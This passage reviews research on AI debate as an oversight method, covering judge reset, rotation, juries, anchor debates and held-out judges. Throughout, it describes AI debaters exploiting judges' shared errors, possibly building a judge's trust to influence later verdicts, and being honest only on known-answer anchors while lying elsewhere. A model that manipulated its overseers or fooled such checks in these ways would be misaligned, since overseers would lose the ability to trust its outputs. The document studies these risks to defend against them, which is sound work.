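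*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) provides a formal model of this problem, called a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores a move from situation s to situation s′ by action a. The dynamic version has a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, and the AI's actions can change θ. A move can therefore be good by the person's preferences before it and bad by their preferences afterwards. In debate, θ would be the part of the judge's state that contains the judge's standards.

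If developers reward debaters by the judge's original standards, they discourage debaters from teaching the judge anything that would justify changing those standards. If they use the judge's later standards, they reward debaters for changing the standards. The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment and concludes that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. It also shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence when preferences can change. These results come from a formal model and don't show how easily a debater could change a real judge's values.

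### What has anyone tested with debaters?

Researchers have shown that AI debaters learn to exploit a judge's existing weaknesses, but not that they learn to create new ones. Arnesen and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues, trained debaters against a judge with fixed weights, so the debaters couldn't affect later verdicts. Radhakrishnan's judge did learn alongside its debaters, but his results cover the judge's accuracy, not whether the debaters influenced what it learned. The New York debaters came closest to having a reason to plan ahead, because they argued for months and appeared on leaderboards that averaged their scores, but Michael and colleagues didn't test whether any of them sacrificed one debate to win another.

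The evidence that people build trust and then betray it comes from studies of senders who had no opponent, and the honest-judge argument is a thought experiment. The exploitation theorems concern learning algorithms in simple games, and nobody has shown that human or AI judges learn in a mean-based way. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing are largely consistent with no-regret learning, but this doesn't show which kind of no-regret algorithm the bidders resemble.

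The question is becoming more practical. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk that FAR.AI published, describes a set-up in which debaters train on a human judge's confidence while the judge gets feedback over many questions. The speaker calls this "effectively training the human judge". If the same person judges the same debaters repeatedly, the debaters could gain reward by influencing what the judge learns, and only the way developers assign rewards and select models would prevent this.

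Researchers could test this cheaply with an AI judge that keeps its last ten debates in context. They would train some debaters on the reward from single debates and others on the total reward from ten in a row, always against the same frozen opponent. Both groups would then debate in front of two judges, one with an empty context and one that remembered its earlier debates with them. If the debaters trained on totals had an advantage only with the judge that remembered them, they would have learned to influence the judge's memory.

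## What is gained and lost by resetting or replacing judges?

Clearing a judge's memory after every debate is the simplest way to stop debaters from strategically building up trust with that judge. But it also removes whatever the judge has learned about checking claims, while the debaters keep everything they have learned about judges.

### Restoring a model, replacing a person

Developers can reset an AI judge exactly. Clearing its context removes earlier debates, and reloading an old checkpoint undoes any training since then. The restored judge is as likely to give each verdict as it was before, so it is prone to the same errors.

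Nobody can reset a human judge. This limitation affected OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, and *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still treats it as a difficulty for such experiments.

With human judges, organisers can bring in a new person for each debate, rotate judges so that nobody stays with the same debaters for long, or avoid giving judges questions related to ones they have already seen. Each of these removes only part of what a judge has learned from earlier debates. A judge who moves to a new topic loses the benefit of knowing the old one but keeps any habit of trusting quotations. Rotating judges among debaters achieves little if all the debaters are copies of one model.

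A person who replaces a human judge probably won't share that judge's unusual blind spots, but restoring a model from a checkpoint brings back the same judge, which will certainly have the same blind spots.

### How experiments limit carry-over

The materials Carro and colleagues used show why they gave each participant only one debate. They wrote ten claims about each of ten scientific and technological topics, and learning about one claim can give away another. For example, someone who doubts that supersonic aircraft exist might read a debate about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and conclude that such flights must have existed. That person could then guess, without another debate, whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

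After the debate, participants who were asked about a related claim were right 58.4% of the time, and those asked about the claim they had just read about were right 57.6% of the time. These figures suggest that nearly all the benefit carried over, but the 95% interval for the first runs from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no carry-over. Carry-over as large as the figures suggest would seriously contaminate an experiment that reused its judges.

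*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment that reused judges on one subject, COVID-19. Participants completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies, so the 448 debates needed only about 50 people. But most verdicts came from people who had already read several arguments about the same disease. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, although knowledge from earlier sessions may have raised the scores in both. Michael and colleagues limited this problem in New York by never giving a judge two questions about the same story.

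Ought went furthest, but for a different reason. Its researchers wanted to know whether a group can do complex intellectual work when each person sees only a small part of it, an approach called factored cognition. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* introduces an experiment in which the researchers wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants could identify some false claims by noticing implausible steps in the arguments for them. If this worked well enough in general, no individual's memory would matter, and anyone could replace anyone else. *Solving math problems by relay* describes a related attempt to find out how hard it is for a group to solve mathematics problems without shared context.

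Workers without shared context can miss errors that are visible only when two steps are compared. Suppose one step shows that a reviewer called a film "hysterical", meaning very funny, and a later step treats the word as a complaint about overacting. Each step looks reasonable alone. Human debaters in OpenAI's early experiments sometimes won by using this kind of ambiguity.

### What single-use judges achieved

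In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, participants chose between two statements, read a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Some of them also discussed the debate afterwards, either with other participants or with two AI models. For the last two rows of the table, the researchers combined existing answers from people who had read the same kind of debate.

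| Condition | Right at the start | Right after reading | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Only debate alone and the two kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028 for each). The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates the effect of a debate, because that group happened to start below chance. Across the three groups who read debates, average accuracy rose from about 48% to 58%. The debate and consultancy groups differed by nine points in final accuracy, which could easily be due to chance with the 80 to 90 people per group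 that the percentages imply. The case for debate over consultancy therefore rests more on how people changed their answers than on their final accuracy.

Voting also added less than the table suggests. Individually, the people whose answers went into the votes were right 61.3% of the time, so voting raised accuracy by only about one point. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 67% of the time. There were only about 72 groups, too few to show whether the gap between the expected and actual results is real.

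Weighting votes by confidence did slightly better, and confidence was somewhat informative. Participants who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of answers were that confident. An overseer who kept only those answers would need three to four people for each usable verdict.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. Among judges given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068), and three other large commercial models changed little. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of the commercial models already had the factual knowledge, so debate could add little. The researchers also told some judges to adopt a true or a false general belief, so that their accuracy started near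 50%. Debate then improved GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, but made no significant difference to the other three.

None of the debaters trained against these judges, so the results show how fresh judges perform against capable debaters who have not yet learned what fools the judges.

### The debaters keep their memory

A reset clears the judge's state but leaves the debaters' intact. When debaters train, their weights accumulate lessons from every verdict, even if no judge ever returns. Suppose a misleading style of quotation wins 55% of debates that would otherwise be even. A judge who sees only one debate could not notice this. But over 2,000 such debates, each with a different judge, the style wins about 1,100 instead of 1,000, so training will favour it.

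Some notation shows which errors a reset removes from the debaters' reach. Let eᵢ(x) be the probability that judge i wrongly sides with the dishonest debater after reading transcript x. It has two parts:

eᵢ(x) = b(x) + dᵢ(x)

Here b(x) is the average over everyone who might judge, and dᵢ(x) is how much judge i differs from that average. A dishonest debater who always faces judge 1 gains from transcripts that raise b or d₁. If every debate has a new judge, the individual differences average out over training, and the debater gains only by learning to raise b. Replacing judges therefore protects against exploits of one judge's quirks but not of errors that judges share.

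An AI judge that developers restore to its original state after each debate gives no such protection, because the debaters face the same judge every time. It can't come to trust a debater over several debates, but the debaters can learn both its quirks and the errors it shares with other judges, as they did with the frozen judge that Kenton and colleagues used.

People seem to share errors that debaters could learn to exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the researchers selected rhetoric for its effect on AI models, and it also swayed the human participants, even though they were single-use judges. This suggests that a debater could practise on AI judges and then persuade people it has never met, although the researchers didn't test whether rhetoric that failed on the models would have worked just as well on people.

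Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make the theoretical case in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, they show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also argue that a protocol needs to be robust in the worst case, over all the claims a debater could steer towards. Carro and colleagues accept that their own results cover only the average case.

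Judges can be wrong much more often in debates than on the questions people normally ask, because trained debaters choose what to argue about. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers judges who are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, although nobody knows which ones. The value of ε depends on which questions people count. If judges are wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask, but debaters steer half of all debates into that 1%, the judges will be wrong in about half of debates without having become any worse.

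The post proposes changing the debate instead of the judge. Alice tries to show that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob can overrule the human judges' answers on up to a fraction ε of the questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that still holds if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, whichever ones they are. The protocol takes a snapshot of Bob before the debate and consults this copy on each question. Resetting the copy every time stops Bob from changing his mind about which answers to overrule.

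This protection sacrifices some true claims. A reader of the post asked what happens when the right answer depends on a handful of questions, such as those about whether one particular computer program ever stops. Bob could overrule every relevant answer and stay well within his limit. The reader also asked how anyone could verify ε for questions with no known answers. One reply was to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions and see how often the ordinary judges disagree with them. This requires knowing which questions to sample, and it misses errors that the experts share.

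Replacing judges often can even give debaters more shared errors to exploit. If every judge is a beginner, the average error b includes everything beginners get wrong, such as stopping too early.

### How much practice is worth giving up?

Nobody has measured how quickly debate judges improve, so the numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose a judge's accuracy rises steadily from 70% to 80% over the first 20 debates and then stays there. A judge who does 50 debates averages 75% over the first 20 and 80% over the other 30:

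(20 × 75% + 30 × 80%) / 50 = 78%

Single-use judges are right 70% of the time. Replacing the judge after every debate is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents exploitation that would lower accuracy by more than 8 percentage points.

A comparison between keeping and resetting a judge should count only the exploitation that a reset prevents. Suppose debaters lower an experienced judge's accuracy from 78% to 66%, and 9 of those 12 points come from errors that new judges share. If single-use judges would otherwise be right 70% of the time, those errors would reduce their accuracy to 61%, so replacing the experienced judge would lower accuracy by 5 points.

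Organisers can also replace judges less often. Suppose debaters gradually learn how to exploit each judge, which costs c points of accuracy for every debate the judge has done, and that this loss disappears when a new judge takes over. A judge who stays for n debates, where n is at least 20, then has an average accuracy in per cent of about

80 − 100/n − cn/2

The second term is the loss from inexperience, and the third is the loss from exploitation. The average is highest when n = √(200/c). If c is 0.1, it is best to keep a judge for about 45 debates, which gives an average of 75.5%. Keeping the same judge for 200 debates would give 69.5%, slightly worse than using each judge once. If c is 0.5 or more, debaters learn about the judge at least as fast as the judge learns about debates, and keeping judges longer brings no benefit.

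These averages count all mistakes equally, but some mistakes do more harm in training than others. An inexperienced judge's scattered mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of rewards, whereas the mistakes that debaters exploit all push them in the same direction. Developers might therefore reasonably give up more than 8 points of accuracy gained from practice to avoid losing 8 points to exploitation.

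Training judges before they start avoids most of the beginners' mistakes but adds to the reading. If every judge begins with 20 practice debates, a judge who is replaced after one useful verdict has read 21 debates to produce it. A judge who stays for 50 debates after practice reads 1.4 debates per useful verdict.

Using fresh judges also requires many more people. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 for about 15 minutes, which included instructions, a comprehension check and a practice round, and they excluded 31 of the 400 who finished. At those rates, 10,000 usable verdicts from single-use judges would cost about $49,000 in basic pay, which an AI company could easily afford, but would require more than 10,800 people. If each judge stayed for 50 debates, a little over 200 would be enough. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention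 and throughput as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, and using each judge only once makes that bottleneck worse.

### Do juries break up shared errors?

A jury can't outvote an error that most of its members share. The usual formula for the variance of an average shows how much correlation matters. If the errors of n judges have correlation ρ, their average vote is about as reliable as that of

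n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated ρ for juries made of repeated samples from one model. On one benchmark, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. By the formula, seven Qwen3 judges with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent judges, and seven MiniMax judges with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 1.35. Even an unlimited number of MiniMax judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Mixing models from different families did not restore independence, at least when all the judges had the same prompt.

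Different AI judges' mistakes can overlap almost completely. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer on 82 of 83 questions where a different kind of AI judge had been confidently wrong. The juries were never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. The answer key may have been wrong on some of the 83 questions, which is one reason four judges might disagree with it. Even so, checking the first judge's confident verdicts against the jury's would have revealed almost nothing.

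Carro and colleagues had more success with diverse AI panels, but only when the members talked to each other. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven diverse judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not significantly change the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which went from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Copies that were right were also more likely to give in than copies that were wrong, though the reverse was true in diverse panels. Requiring three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%.

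These panels don't show whether diversity solves the problem. The varied judges had different underlying models and different assigned personas, so either could explain the benefit. The researchers also told a narrow majority of judges to start with a true belief in half the panels and a false one in the other half, which kept the accuracy of majority votes among copies close to 50% almost by design. They didn't test voting among varied AI judges, although independent voting did best with people.

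Juries that mix people and AI models have been tested even less. Carro and colleagues had participants discuss a debate with two AI models, but they assigned each model one of the two statements to argue for. The discussion was closer to a second debate than to a jury, and it didn't significantly improve people's accuracy.

How well a jury withstands a corrupted judge also depends on how it combines its verdicts. *RoPoLL*, a theoretical study of AI juries, shows that when a jury averages its members' scores, a single corrupted judge can distort the result without limit, while a more robust method tolerates corruption in up to half the jury. The distortion is limited when the scores are probabilities, because they must lie between 0% and 100%, but one judge can still change the verdict. If six judges give the right answer a 55% chance and a seventh gives it 0%, the average is 47% and the wrong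 answer wins. The median is still 55%, so using it would keep the right answer. Neither the average nor the median helps if a debater has found an argument that misleads most of the jury.

### Anchor debates and held-out judges

All of these protocols can fail without anyone noticing, because debate is meant for questions with no known answers. As a partial check, organisers mix anchor debates, which do have known answers, into a judge's ordinary work and track how often the judge gets them right.

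Individual judges see too few anchors, which are debates on questions with known answers, for organisers to tell whether a judge's accuracy has changed. If one debate in twenty is an anchor, a judge who does 50 debates will see two or three. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, organisers would need about 290 anchors from before the fall and 290 from after it, so they would have to pool results from many judges. They also have to decide whether to tell judges the answers, which helps them learn but may teach them cues that work only on anchors.

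Accuracy on anchors can fall because the judges have changed or because the debaters have. To find out which, organisers could keep transcripts from early in training and show them to experienced and new judges who haven't read them. If the experienced judges do worse than the new ones on these old transcripts, the judges have probably drifted, since the transcripts haven't changed. If both groups do well on old transcripts but badly on new ones, the debaters have probably found an error that judges share. If only the experienced judges do badly on the new transcripts, the debaters are probably exploiting something those judges have learned.

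The new judges in this comparison are held-out judges, meaning people or models whose verdicts are never used as rewards to train debaters. A trick that depends on the training judges' habits should therefore work less well on them. For example, if a debater arguing for wrong answers wins 45% of its debates before the training judges but only 30% before held-out judges, about 15 points of its success come from something peculiar to the training judges. If it wins 45% before both, the two groups may still share the same weakness. Held-out judges also stop being held out if developers repeatedly use their verdicts to choose between versions of a debater, because this selection has the same effect as training on the verdicts, only more slowly.

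Anchors have a similar weakness, because debaters who can tell which questions have known answers can be honest on those and lie on the rest. Organisers need anchors that look like the other questions, such as recent results that the debaters couldn't have learned in training, but these are hard to find in large numbers.

### Six protocols compared

The table shows what each protocol does when organisers use it on its own. "Known answers" means anchor debates or another test with an answer key.

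| Protocol | Protects against | Costs | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use judges | Trust-building, topic carry-over, fatigue and exploits of one person's quirks | One person per verdict, and no benefit from practice | New judges' accuracy on known answers falls as the debaters train |
| Rotation | Long exposure to the same debaters or topic | Some lost practice, and more judges to recruit | Judges get worse towards the end of their terms |
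| Training, then holding fixed | Drift, and debaters who try to influence later verdicts | No way to learn about new tricks; exact only for AI judges | Rewards keep rising while accuracy on known answers falls |
| Continued learning with anchor debates | Tricks that feedback can expose, and drift that would otherwise go unnoticed | A supply of realistic questions with known answers | Experienced judges do worse than new ones on the same transcripts |
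| Held-out judges | Undetected exploits of the training judges | Verdicts that give the debaters no reward | Training and held-out judges agree on known questions but are both wrong |
| Mixed juries | Errors that only a minority of members make | Several verdicts per debate | Members make the same mistakes on known questions |

Whether a judge is frozen or keeps learning may also affect how much debate helps. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports an experiment that varied how strongly AI agents optimised their arguments before an image-classifying judge. With a frozen judge, accuracy fell in consultancy as the agents became more capable but stayed level in debate. When the researchers trained the judge on the agents' arguments, debate and consultancy worked about equally well. In that setting, having an opponent seems to have mattered mainly because the frozen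 judge couldn't adapt.

Even with the frozen judge, debate did only slightly better than combining the same judge's verdicts on many random selections of pixels. The researchers suspect that the opponent mostly made the judge harder to hack, rather than helping it solve problems beyond its own ability. The result may not carry over to written arguments, where an opponent can explain what is wrong with a claim.

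Several of the protocols work better together. For instance, 200 people could each judge 50 debates after some training, giving 10,000 verdicts, with no judge seeing the same topic twice. If 600 of the debates were anchors, organisers could detect a ten-point fall in accuracy between the first and second halves of the programme. Held-out judges could read the same 600 transcripts, which would add only 6% to the total reading and show whether the debaters had learned something specific to the original 200 judges. An error common to both groups would still appear in the anchor results if the debaters used it on questions with known answers.
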